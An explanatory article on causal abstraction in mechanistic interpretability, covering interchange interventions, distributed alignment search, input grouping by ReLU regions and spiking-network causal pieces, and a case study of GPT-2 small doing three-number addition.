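# Explaining a neural network by sorting its inputs into groups that share a causal model

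## How a causal model can explain a neural network

A neural network takes in numbers that encode an input, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and returns numbers that encode an answer. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find the algorithm a trained network follows to get from input to answer. In one approach, causal abstraction, they state the suspected algorithm as a small causal model, then change quantities inside the network and check whether its answers change as the causal model predicts. A simple algorithm often passes this check for some inputs and fails it for others, so researchers have begun to sort the inputs into groups, looking for a causal model that holds within each one.

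Anyone who has a neural network's weights can replay its computation one multiplication at a time and still not know from the replay whether the network is safe to deploy or treats groups of people fairly. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab see something of a paradox in this. Judging safety and fairness takes an explanation that people can follow and that is still true to the low-level details. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this to an idea from the philosophy of science, that explaining an outcome means answering questions about what would have happened had things been different. On this view, an algorithm explains a network if it correctly predicts what the network would do after someone altered its internal workings.

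Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, took GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it further until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. The network might add the first two numbers and then the third, add the last two and then the first, or add all three at once. These algorithms all give the same answers, so a perfect score doesn't show which of them the network uses.

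### Networks and algorithms as causal models

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and one mechanism per variable. The mechanism $F_X$ is a function that computes the value of $X$ from the values of other variables. Inputs are variables that depend on no others, outputs are variables that no others depend on, and the rest are intermediate variables. In the models considered here, no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, so once the inputs are set, the mechanisms determine a unique value for every other variable.

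The first algorithm for the addition task has inputs $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, one intermediate variable $P$ and an output $O$:

$$P = X + Y, \qquad O = P + Z$$

On the input (4,2,8), this model gives $P = 6$ and $O = 14$. An alternative model with $P = Y + Z$ and $O = X + P$ also gives $O = 14$, but its intermediate value is $P = 10$. The two models give the same output on all 1,000 possible inputs.

The two models respond differently to interventions. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Setting $P$ to 12 while the first model processes (4,2,8) gives 12 + 8 = 20, regardless of the values of $X$ and $Y$. The same intervention on the rival gives 4 + 12 = 16. A causal model therefore specifies both the answer to each question and what would happen if one of its internal quantities had been different.

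A neural network fits the definition of a causal model. Each neuron is a variable, and its mechanism is a weighted sum of earlier neurons, usually followed by a simple nonlinear function. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), any program can also take the form of a causal model. The network then serves as the low-level model, and the algorithm researchers suspect it implements serves as the high-level model.

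GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt "X+Y+Z=", with numbers in place of the letters, has six tokens. The network keeps a vector of 768 numbers at each token's position, and twelve layers update these vectors in turn. Each layer can carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and adds its result to the existing vectors. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. After any given layer, the residual stream for an addition prompt holds 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers, which must contain everything the network has computed so far that can still affect the answer. If the network adds $X$ and $Y$ first, some part of those 4,608 numbers should behave like $P$.

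### Interchange interventions

Setting $P$ to 12 is easy in the high-level model, where $P$ is a number. In the network, nobody knows beforehand which activations correspond to 12. An interchange intervention solves this by taking the activations from another run. It runs a model on one input, the base, while fixing one internal quantity at the value that quantity has on a second input, the source.

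With (4,2,8) as the base and (3,9,7) as the source, the first addition model behaves like this:

| Run | Inputs | P = X+Y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (4,2,8) | 6 | 14 |
| Source | (3,9,7) | 12 | 19 |
| Base, with P taken from the source | (4,2,8) | 12 | 20 |

The third row is a prediction about the network. To test it, an experimenter picks the activations suspected of carrying $X + Y$ and records their values while the network processes (3,9,7). The experimenter then runs the network on (4,2,8), replaces the same activations with the recorded values, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The test succeeds if the network outputs 20.

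Wrong answers are also informative. If the output stays at 14, the copied activations did not affect the answer. An output of 19 suggests that they carried the entire total. If they carried only $Y$, we would expect 4 + 9 + 8 = 21.

One successful swap is weak evidence that the copied activations carry $X + Y$, because another hypothesis can predict the same output. If they carry $Y + Z$ instead, the swap brings in 9 + 7 = 16 from the source, the network adds $X = 4$ from the base, and the output is again 20. Changing the source to (3,9,2) separates the two hypotheses, because the $X + Y$ hypothesis still predicts 20 while the $Y + Z$ hypothesis predicts 15. Experimenters therefore test many pairs of inputs.

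Much of the literature calls this operation activation patching, but some researchers also use that name for overwriting activations with zeros or averages. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, proposes reserving "interchange intervention" for cases where the new value comes from an actual run on another input. A good reason to prefer such values is that the high-level model determines what they should mean, which it doesn't do for an arbitrary vector. For example, the high-level model gives $P$ a definite value on (3,9,7), so the activations recorded on (3,9,7) should represent that value.

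### Alignment and causal abstraction

The experiment depends on a claim about which low-level variables correspond to each high-level variable. An alignment states this claim by assigning each high-level variable a set of low-level variables and a function that translates their values into values of the high-level variable. The remaining low-level variables go into a leftover set, which the comparison ignores.

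The task determines the translation for inputs and outputs (the token "4" means 4), but the experimenter has to construct it for intermediate variables. The activations of the chosen part of the network on (3,9,7) must translate to $P = 12$, because $P$ is 12 for that input in the high-level model. If two inputs produce identical activations in the chosen part but have different values of $P$, no translation function exists and the alignment fails before anyone intervenes.

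Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level model, $b$ for a base input and $i$ for an intervention on the network. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network into states of the high-level model, and let $\omega$ translate interventions. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, under the given alignment, when

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{i}(b)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(b)\big)$$

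for every base input and every intervention that the alignment can translate. The left side intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the result. The right side translates the input and the intervention first and then runs the small model. In the example the left side is the number the network returns after the swap, and the right side is 20. Causal abstraction holds when the two routes always end in the same place.

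In a small enough system, one can check exhaustively whether the network always behaves as the causal model predicts. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches. The alignment assigns four of the eight neurons in the network's first hidden layer to each variable. In one test case, the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". In the source input, the second pair is two triangles. Copying the values of the second group of four neurons from source to base changes the network's answer to "true",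 as the algorithm requires.

With three shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, where each variable takes its value from a different source. The paper's code confirms that the condition holds for every combination. But the weights were chosen to make it hold, whereas in a trained network the hard part is finding the alignment.

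### Distributed alignment search

Early work tested candidate alignments one by one, assigning each high-level variable to its own set of neurons. The number of candidates quickly becomes too large to search. A deeper problem is that a network may spread two variables across the same neurons, so that each neuron carries some information about both.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem in a network with only two hidden neurons. It computes "and": the output should be true only if both inputs are 1. The hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, roughly

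$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and the network answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero. It gets all four input combinations right. The high-level model has one intermediate variable for each input and joins them with "and".

One test uses (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source, and copies the first variable from the source to the base. Both variables in the high-level model are then true, so it outputs "true". The natural alignment pairs the first variable with the first neuron. In the network, the base gives $h = (-0.34,\ 0.94)$, and the copy replaces $h_1$ with the source's value, 0.60. The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false" and the test fails.

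If we rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before swapping, we undo the rotation in the weights, so the base becomes (0,1) and the source becomes (1,1). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (1,1). Rotating forward again gives $h = (0.60,\ 1.28)$, the sum is 0.08, and the network outputs "true". The same network and algorithm now give the same result on every swap, so the earlier failure came from the experimenter's choice of coordinates.

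Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a rotation by training. For each base and source the procedure has the following steps.

1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and take the activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at a chosen place.
2. Rotate both into new coordinates.
3. Replace $k$ of the base's coordinates with those of the source, leaving the others alone.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the network's run on the base, and let the later layers finish.

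If the rows of a matrix $R$ are the $k$ directions in question, at right angles to one another and each of length one, the four steps amount to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + R^{\top}\left(R\,h_s - R\,h_b\right)$$

The term $R\,h_b$ gives the components of the base activation along those directions, and $R\,h_s$ gives those of the source. The formula replaces the first with the second and leaves the part of $h_b$ at right angles to the $k$ directions unchanged. That part includes any other variables of the high-level model that the network encodes, along with activity that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as causally irrelevant to behaviour.

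At the start of training the directions are arbitrary and most swaps give the wrong answer. DAS improves them by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains networks in the first place, on the loss

$$\text{Loss}(R) = \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}(R,s)}(b),\ \mathcal{H}_{P \leftarrow P(s)}(b)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}(R,s)}(b)$ is the network's output on the base after the swap, $\mathcal{H}_{P \leftarrow P(s)}(b)$ is the high-level model's output after the matching intervention, and CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives high probability to the high-level model's answer. For the base (4,2,8) and the source (3,9,7), the loss is lower for directions whose swap makes the network answer 20. Training adjusts only $R$ and leaves the network's weights and the high-level model fixed, so DAS searches for a variable without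 training the network to have one. Researchers disagree about how far such a flexible search can still produce an alignment that misdescribes the network.

The experimenter still chooses where in the network to search and the number of directions $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns $k$. Pîslar and colleagues used the original DAS on the addition network. They searched the whole residual stream after each of the twelve layers, with $k$ set to 64, 128 or 256, and trained each search on 256,000 examples. At the largest setting, the hypothesis about $X + Y$ is that 256 of the 4,608 directions carry the partial sum.

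### Interchange intervention accuracy

Exact causal abstraction allows no exceptions, and trained networks seldom meet that standard. Researchers therefore count. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model return the same output. For a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of base and source pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(b,s)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}(R,s)}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{P \leftarrow P(s)}(b)\Big]$$

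where the bracket with the 1 in front counts one for a match and zero otherwise. The addition task has 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs. An IIA of 1 for every variable means, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) puts it in formal terms, that all the tested interventions have the same effect in both models. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. That makes IIA the stricter measure, and a network with perfect accuracy can score poorly on it.

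In their 2023 paper on DAS, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the hierarchical equality task until it made no mistakes, then looked for the two variables that record whether each pair matches. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while the best assignment of the variables to whole neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%. They also tested a different high-level model, in which the layer stores only the identity of the first shape. This model solves the task equally well, but its IIA stayed near 50%, about what random guessing would score with two possible answers.

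Extreme accuracies are easy to interpret, but most results on language models lie between them. In the addition network, Pîslar and colleagues found that no hypothesis about a partial sum was fully accurate at the middle layers. They ask whether an alignment on which 70% of interchange interventions succeed gives an explanation that is mostly right or one that could be completely misleading.

The hypothesis that a network adds $X$ and $Y$ first can be correct for most inputs and still have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only about 70%. If the network does this on 84% of inputs and something else on the rest, and a swap succeeds only when the base and source are both among the 84%, the IIA is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70%. The hypothesis is then wrong only in claiming to cover all inputs.

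On a task with two possible answers, the high-level model can often agree with the network even when nothing inside the network corresponds to the hypothesis for any input. If each answers "true" 82% of the time after the swaps, independently of the other, they will agree on about 70% of pairs.

Chance matches are less common in the addition task because there are many possible totals. If the copied directions carry $Y + Z$, the $X + Y$ hypothesis matches the output on only 6.7% of all pairs, those where $X - Z$ is the same in base and source, as in (4,2,8) and (3,9,7). An IIA of 70% would therefore be hard to explain by coincidence alone. It would still not show which inputs the hypothesis fits, or whether it fits any sizeable set of inputs throughout. IIA is an average over pairs, so the same number of failures gives the same IIA whether they all involve a few inputs that the network handles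 differently or are spread across all inputs.

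## Grouping inputs by their effects or by the neurons they activate

Interchange interventions test an existing hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. Researchers have also grouped inputs without first hypothesising an algorithm, either by comparing how the inputs affect a behaviour or by checking which neurons each input activates.

### Inputs with the same effect

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) wanted to define which property of an image causes a behaviour in a person, animal, robot or single neuron. An image has thousands of pixels, and no single pixel is a sensible candidate for the cause, so their method, causal feature learning, groups whole images. Two images belong to the same group if setting the input to either one gives the behaviour the same probability.

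In the running example, two hidden coins determine the image. If the first coin lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and if the second lands heads, it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour depends on the horizontal bar and, separately, on the first coin. Suppose the probability of the behaviour is 0.1, plus 0.4 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.3 if the first coin landed heads.

| Image contains | Probability when the image occurs by itself | Probability when an experimenter puts the image there |
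|---|---|---|
| No bar | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.80 | 0.65 |

A naturally occurring vertical bar is a sign that the first coin landed heads, so it predicts the behaviour. Drawing the bar in an experiment does not affect the coin or make the behaviour more likely. Chalupka and colleagues compare this to a barometer, which predicts the weather, although moving its needle does not change the weather.

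The middle column gives the observational grouping, which puts images $i$ and $j$ together when $P(T \mid I=i) = P(T \mid I=j)$, where $T$ is the behaviour and $I$ the image. The last column gives the causal grouping, which uses the probability after a manipulation:

$$P(T \mid \mathrm{man}(I=i)) = \sum_{h} P(T \mid I=i,\, h)\,P(h)$$

Here $h$ runs over the hidden factors that influence both the image and the behaviour. The formula weights them by how common they are overall, because an image that the experimenter chose carries no information about them. The example has four observational groups, which combine in pairs to form two causal groups.

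The causal coarsening theorem generalises this. For almost all probability distributions that produce a given observational grouping, the causal grouping merges observational groups and never splits one. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a distribution picked at random has no chance of being one. An exception occurs only if two images with different effects happen to have exactly the same observed probability. If we change the 0.3 in the example to 0.4, the vertical bar and the horizontal bar each have an observed probability of 0.5 when they occur alone, but their effects are 0.3 and 0.7. Exact ties like this are negligible in theory, but with limited data an experimenter can't tell 0.50 from 0.51, so near-ties cause trouble too.

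If the theorem applies, one experiment per observational group is enough, rather than one per image. Chalupka and colleagues tried this on simulated images with bars. They trained a neural network on the resulting causal labels and used it to add or remove the cause while changing each image as little as possible. Almost 40% of the changes failed at first, compared with about 6% after twenty rounds of new experiments and retraining.

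The definition requires inputs in the same group to have exactly equal effects. In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson object that this ignores what the groups are for, so the method can separate inputs that would be more practical to merge, or merge inputs that there is a practical reason to separate. They propose a version that takes these practical considerations into account.

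A more basic limitation is that neither the observational nor the causal grouping shows how a neural network computes its output. When an experimenter chooses the input and the network computes its output from that input alone, no hidden factor affects both, so the two groupings are the same. Each group consists of the inputs that give the same output. In the addition task, the 1,000 inputs fall into 28 groups, one for each total from 3 to 30. The inputs (4,2,8) and (3,9,2) are in the same group because both add up to 14, even if the network starts by adding the first two numbers in one case and the last two in the other. The inputs (4,2,8) and (4,2,7) are in different groups even if the network handles them in the same way. An experimenter could instead choose the activity of an internal neuron as the behaviour. The groups would then show what that neuron responds to, but still not how the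 network computes the response.

### Inputs that switch on the same neurons

The network's own equations offer another way to form groups. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A unit is therefore either on or off for any given input. Take a network with two inputs and two such units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

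When $x_1$ is larger, only the first unit is on and $y = x_1 - x_2$. When $x_2$ is larger, only the second is on and $y = x_2 - x_1$. The network computes the distance between the two numbers, using a different formula for each group of inputs.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,2) | 3 | 0 | 3 | $x_1 - x_2$ |
| (9,1) | 8 | 0 | 8 | $x_1 - x_2$ |
| (2,5) | 0 | 3 | 3 | $x_2 - x_1$ |

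Causal feature learning would group (5,2) with (2,5) because the output is 3 for both. Grouping by activations instead puts (5,2) with (9,1), because the same unit produces the output for both.

On the line $x_1 = x_2$, both units are off and both formulas give zero. Whether the line counts as a third group depends on the definition of a region, and the definitions in the literature are not equivalent, according to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025). *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) counts only connected open regions, which excludes the line.

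The same procedure works for any network of this kind. With one hidden layer, the output is

$$f(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,D(x)\,(Wx + b) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $W$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ hold the weights and $b$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ the constants that the network adds. $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Inputs with the same on/off pattern share the same $D$, so one linear formula, plus a constant, gives the output for all of them. Each unit's condition for being on is a linear inequality, so the group is a region with flat sides, a convex polytope. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves this for networks with several layers and bases an exact method of interpretation on it.

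### How layers multiply the groups

With two inputs, each unit in the first layer has a straight line as its boundary, with the unit on at one side and off at the other. Suppose $m$ lines already divide the plane and we add another. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, the new line crosses the others at $m$ points, which cut it into $m + 1$ segments. Each segment splits one region in two, so the new line adds $m + 1$ regions. Starting from one region, $m$ lines give

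$$\binom{m}{2} + m + 1$$

regions, which is 56 for ten units. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible settings, so most settings never occur. For $n$ units and $n_0$ inputs, the maximum is $\sum_{i=0}^{n_0}\binom{n}{i}$. The network in the example has only two regions, although two units allow four, because its units share a boundary.

A second layer draws its boundaries in terms of what the first layer computes. Suppose two more units measure how far $y$ is from 2:

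$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - y)$$

The new boundary is at $y = 2$. Since $y$ is the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$, it reaches 2 once in each of the existing groups, and both groups split. With $d = x_1 - x_2$, the four formulas are:

| Group | Output $v$ |
|---|---|
| $d > 2$ | $d - 2$ |
| $0 < d < 2$ | $2 - d$ |
| $-2 < d < 0$ | $2 + d$ |
| $d < -2$ | $-d - 2$ |

A third layer that measures how far $v$ is from 1 splits every group again, at $d = \pm 1$ and $d = \pm 3$, making eight groups. If this pattern continues, ten layers of two units each give 1,024 groups, while twenty units in a single layer give at most 211. According to Pascanu and colleagues, the number grows this way because a layer sends separate parts of the input space to the same activations, so whatever later layers do to those activations applies in all of those parts.

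Wider layers multiply the number of groups faster. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a formula from earlier work for how many regions a network can have with suitable weights. With two inputs and ten units per layer, the formula gives at least 280 regions for two layers and 1,400 for three.

Those weights are chosen to produce many regions, and typical networks have far fewer. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that the average number of regions along a line through the input space, over random weights, grows at most in proportion to the number of neurons. Their bound for the whole input space grows like the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of input dimensions, which is modest for two dimensions but too large to be useful for an image with thousands of pixels.

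### Causal pieces in spiking networks

Inputs to spiking networks can be grouped in a similar way. A spiking neuron sends a brief pulse, or spike, when its accumulated input, called its potential, reaches a threshold. In the networks considered here, each neuron fires at most once, and the time of its spike carries the information. In *Causal pieces*, Dold and Petersen (2025) group the inputs of such a network by which earlier spikes arrived in time to contribute to the output.

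For example, a neuron might have a threshold of 2 and two incoming connections of weight 1, with each incoming spike making its potential rise by 1 per unit of time after it arrives. If the spikes arrive at times 0 and 3, the neuron fires at time 2, before the second spike arrives. Its causal set, the incoming neurons that fired before it did, contains only the first neuron. If the spikes arrive at times 0 and 1, the potential is 1 when the second arrives, then rises twice as fast and reaches the threshold at time 1.5, so the causal set contains both neurons. If the spikes arrive at times $s_1$ and $s_2$, the neuron fires at $s_1 + 2$ when the causal set contains only the first neuron, at $s_2 + 2$ when it contains only the second, and at $(s_1 + s_2 + 2)/2$ when it contains both. The inputs therefore fall into three groups, each with its own formula.

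In a deeper network, one finds the causal subnetwork for an input by finding the causal sets of the output neurons, then the causal sets of the neurons in those sets, and so on back to the input. A causal piece is the set of all inputs with the same causal subnetwork. Singh, Montúfar and Kutyniok (2026), in *Polyhedral Geometry of Time-to-First-Spike Neural Networks*, call these sets causal regions and treat them as the spiking counterpart of ReLU regions. "Causal" refers only to timing here, so a neuron belongs to the causal set if its spike came early enough, even if its weight is so small that removing it would hardly change anything.

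Dold, Elbrächter and Petersen (2026) derive limits on the number of possible pieces in *Upper Bounds on the Number of Causal Pieces in Spiking Neural Networks*. The crudest limit comes from treating each connection as independently in or out of the subnetwork. Ten neurons with ten inputs have 100 connections and so $2^{100}$ patterns, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Timing excludes most of these. If neuron A fires before neuron B and both receive the same spikes, every spike that reached A before it fired also reached B before it fired, so B's causal set includes all of A's. Two neurons therefore can't each have a cause that the other lacks. With two neurons and two inputs, this removes two of the sixteen patterns. With ten of each, it leaves about $8.8 \times 10^{15}$, which is a poly-Bernoulli number. Multiplying the limits for all layers gives a limit for the whole network. It holds for positive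 and negative weights and for many kinds of spiking neuron.

For particular kinds of neuron, Dold and colleagues get lower limits by counting regions between flat boundaries, as in the ReLU case. The table shows how these limits grow, up to a constant factor, with the width $N$ of the widest layer when the numbers of inputs $N_0$ and layers $L$ are fixed.

| Network | Upper limit on the number of groups |
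|---|---|
| Spiking, potential builds up gradually after each spike | $N^{(4L-3)(N_0-1)}$ |
| Spiking, potential jumps at each spike, then leaks away | $N^{L(N_0-1)}$ |
| Spiking, potential jumps and does not leak | does not depend on $N$ or $L$ |
| ReLU | $N^{L N_0}$ |

In the third row, only the order in which the input spikes arrive matters. Counting ties, two inputs can arrive in three orders and three inputs in thirteen, so a network of any size has at most that many pieces. The limit in the first row may be well above what networks can reach. The 2026 paper builds on a construction by Singh and colleagues to show that exponential growth with depth is unavoidable for such neurons, but it does not determine the best exponent.

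### Too many groups to read

Dold and Petersen prove that, for a common type of spiking neuron, a network with $p$ pieces can't approximate certain curved functions with an error below a constant divided by $p^2$. They also trained 200 small networks on a simple classification task, and those that started with more pieces tended to be more accurate after training. But having many pieces makes a network harder to understand, because each piece has its own formula to read.

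Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, say that listing all the regions of a trained ReLU network takes too much computation to be practical, so they estimate the number by sampling. Dold and Petersen count only the pieces that contain at least one example from the data. This keeps the count manageable, but the explanation may still be too long to be useful. In a network with thousands of units, each of the 1,000 addition problems could have its own on/off pattern. Each formula would then be exact but cover only one input, which is little better than repeating the network's arithmetic. GPT-2 small has no such exact groups, because its units follow a smooth curve instead of switching on at a particular point.

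Many of the splits also make no difference to the computation. If we change the output of the two-unit network from $h_1 + h_2$ to $h_1 - h_2$, it returns $x_1 - x_2$ for every input. The units still switch on and off as before and divide the inputs into two groups, but one formula now covers both. Pascanu and colleagues point out that in deep networks the formulas for different regions depend on shared weights. So a short algorithm may well cover a great many regions at once.

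*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats single polytopes as the atoms of a network and larger regions made of many polytopes as its molecules. Grouping polytopes into these regions requires a rule beyond the neurons' on/off patterns. A hypothesis about the network's algorithm can provide that rule if interventions show which inputs the hypothesis holds for.

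## Writing the stages of a computation as separate causal models

An algorithm usually has several steps, and a network with twelve layers may have reached a different step after each layer. Early layers may still hold the inputs separately while late layers hold only the answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore wrote a small causal model for each quantity that GPT-2 small might hold partway through their three-number addition task, and tested every causal model at every layer.

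The network is a version of GPT-2 small that picks its answer from a fixed list instead of continuing a text. It was trained on 2,560 examples, with fifty passes through the whole set. A random sample of that size would include about 92% of the 1,000 possible inputs, so the network's perfect score comes mostly from problems it had already seen.

### The seven candidate models

Each model has the three inputs, one intermediate variable $P$ and an output $O$. The last column of the table gives the output each model predicts when the base is (4,2,8), the source is (3,9,5), and $P$ takes its value from the source. The base sums to 14 and the source to 17.

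| Model | Mechanism for $P$ | Mechanism for $O$ | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $P = X$ | $O = P + Y + Z$ | 13 |
| Y | $P = Y$ | $O = X + P + Z$ | 21 |
| Z | $P = Z$ | $O = X + Y + P$ | 11 |
| XY | $P = X + Y$ | $O = P + Z$ | 20 |
| YZ | $P = Y + Z$ | $O = X + P$ | 18 |
| XZ | $P = X + Z$ | $O = P + Y$ | 10 |
| XYZ | $P = X + Y + Z$ | $O = P$ | 17 |

The seven predictions all differ from one another and from 14, the output if the swap has no effect. XYZ is the trivial model. Its only intermediate variable is the answer, so it doesn't specify how the network reaches that answer.

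Pîslar and colleagues use the models to describe five possible states of a layer. In the first, the network has added nothing, and the X, Y and Z models should all hold. In three others, it has added two of the numbers, and in the last, all three.

### Which models should pass at each stage

A causal model can pass at a layer that has not yet computed $P$. Suppose a layer still holds $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ in separate directions. Copying the values along the $X$ and $Y$ directions from the source replaces 4 and 2 with 3 and 9, and the later layers then compute 3 + 9 + 8 = 20. The XY model also predicts 20, even though the network had not added anything before the swap.

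This is easiest to see at the input, before the first layer, where the network stores each number as one of ten fixed vectors. The differences between ten vectors span at most nine directions, so copying nine directions at a number's position is enough to replace that number completely. Eighteen directions are enough for two numbers, and 27 for all three. An experimenter allowed to use 64 directions could therefore get a perfect score for all seven models before the network has done any arithmetic.

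To identify a stage, we need to look at which models fail as well as which pass. If a layer holds nothing relevant beyond the quantities in the left column, the pattern should be:

| What the layer holds | Models that should pass |
|---|---|
| $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ separately | All seven |
| $X+Y$, with $Z$ separate | XY, Z and XYZ |
| $Y+Z$, with $X$ separate | YZ, X and XYZ |
| $X+Z$, with $Y$ separate | XZ, Y and XYZ |
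| Only the total | XYZ |

Once a layer holds only the sum of $X$ and $Y$, no swap can replace $X$ without changing $Y$. If the XY and Z models pass at a layer while the X and Y models fail, that would be good evidence that the layer has added $X$ and $Y$.

### What the layers of GPT-2 small hold

Pîslar and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) separately for each combination of model, layer and subspace size, more than 200 searches in all. They ran another 96 with 4 to 32 dimensions for two of the models. The results for 64, 128 and 256 dimensions were similar, and those for 256 look like this:

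| Layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The X, Y and Z models all have high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) |
| 5 to 10 | Accuracy changes gradually, and every model except XYZ is only partly accurate |
| 11 | Only XYZ passes |

In the middle layers, the XY and Z models are more accurate than all the others except the trivial model. This supports the idea that the network adds $X$ and $Y$ first, because a layer that holds $X+Y$ should keep $Z$ separate. But neither model is fully accurate, so no middle layer holds $X+Y$ and a separate $Z$ for all inputs.

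The trivial model scores perfectly at every layer, even layer 1, where the X, Y and Z models show that the three numbers are still separate. Its score is therefore not evidence that the network has computed the total. Replacing the entire residual stream with the source's would make the rest of the run identical to the source run, so the output would be the source's total. The trivial model could fail only if the subspace were too small to hold everything about the input that affects the answer. Its perfect score shows that 256 dimensions are enough.

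The partial scores in the middle layers are harder to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs. It might have added $X$ and $Y$ for one input while still holding all three numbers separately for another. But the scores could also be partial because the network is between stages on every input. Suppose it has computed $X+Y$ but also keeps copies of $X$ and $Y$ that the swap doesn't change, so only a third of a change in $X+Y$ reaches the answer. The swap in the first table would then raise the output from 14 to 16 instead of 20. Such failures would occur throughout the input space, wherever the partial sums of base and source differ enough.

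An average over all pairs can't distinguish these two explanations. If the first is correct, the failures should involve particular inputs, so Pîslar and colleagues then divide the inputs among the models at layer 7.

### Why the network might add X and Y first

Attention, the part of each GPT-2 layer that moves information between positions, moves it only forwards. In the prompt "X+Y+Z=", the network can therefore add $X$ and $Y$ at the position of $Y$ or anywhere after it. It can't compute $Y+Z$ or $X+Z$ until the position of $Z$, where it has access to all three numbers. Pîslar and colleagues think this probably explains why XY does better than the other two pairs.

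Their explanation works only if the network does some of its adding before it reaches $Z$. Research on other models gives some reason to doubt this. *All for One* (2025) prevented input-specific computation in the first layers, let information move between positions only in a few middle layers, and forced all remaining computation to happen at the last token. Accuracy stayed high on many mental arithmetic tasks. The last token has access to every number in the prompt, so left-to-right attention doesn't favor starting with $X$ and $Y$ there. But this experiment shows only that a network can work without adding at earlier positions, and an unrestricted network might still add there.

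*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) is closer to the GPT-2 case, because researchers fine-tuned the model, Pythia 2.8B, on questions with three numbers. They measured how much the answer depends on each layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. After fine-tuning, the MLPs in the middle-to-late layers at the last token had a clear effect on the answer, which they did not have before. Fine-tuning can evidently create a mechanism that the pretrained model lacked.

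The alignments for GPT-2 small cover all six positions at once, so they don't show where $X+Y$ is. One could find out by swapping activations only at the positions of $Y$ and the second plus sign, at a layer before the numbers reach the last token. With (4,2,8) as the base and (3,9,5) as the source, an output of 21 would mean only $Y$ had changed and $X$ reaches the last token by another route. An output of 20 would mean both had changed, though the network might only have gathered $X$ and $Y$ in one place without adding them yet.

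### Testing whether one stage leads to the next

Read in order, the results suggest that the network starts with three numbers, adds $X$ and $Y$, and then adds $Z$. As a causal model with two intermediate variables, this would be

$$P = X + Y, \qquad T = P + Z, \qquad O = T$$

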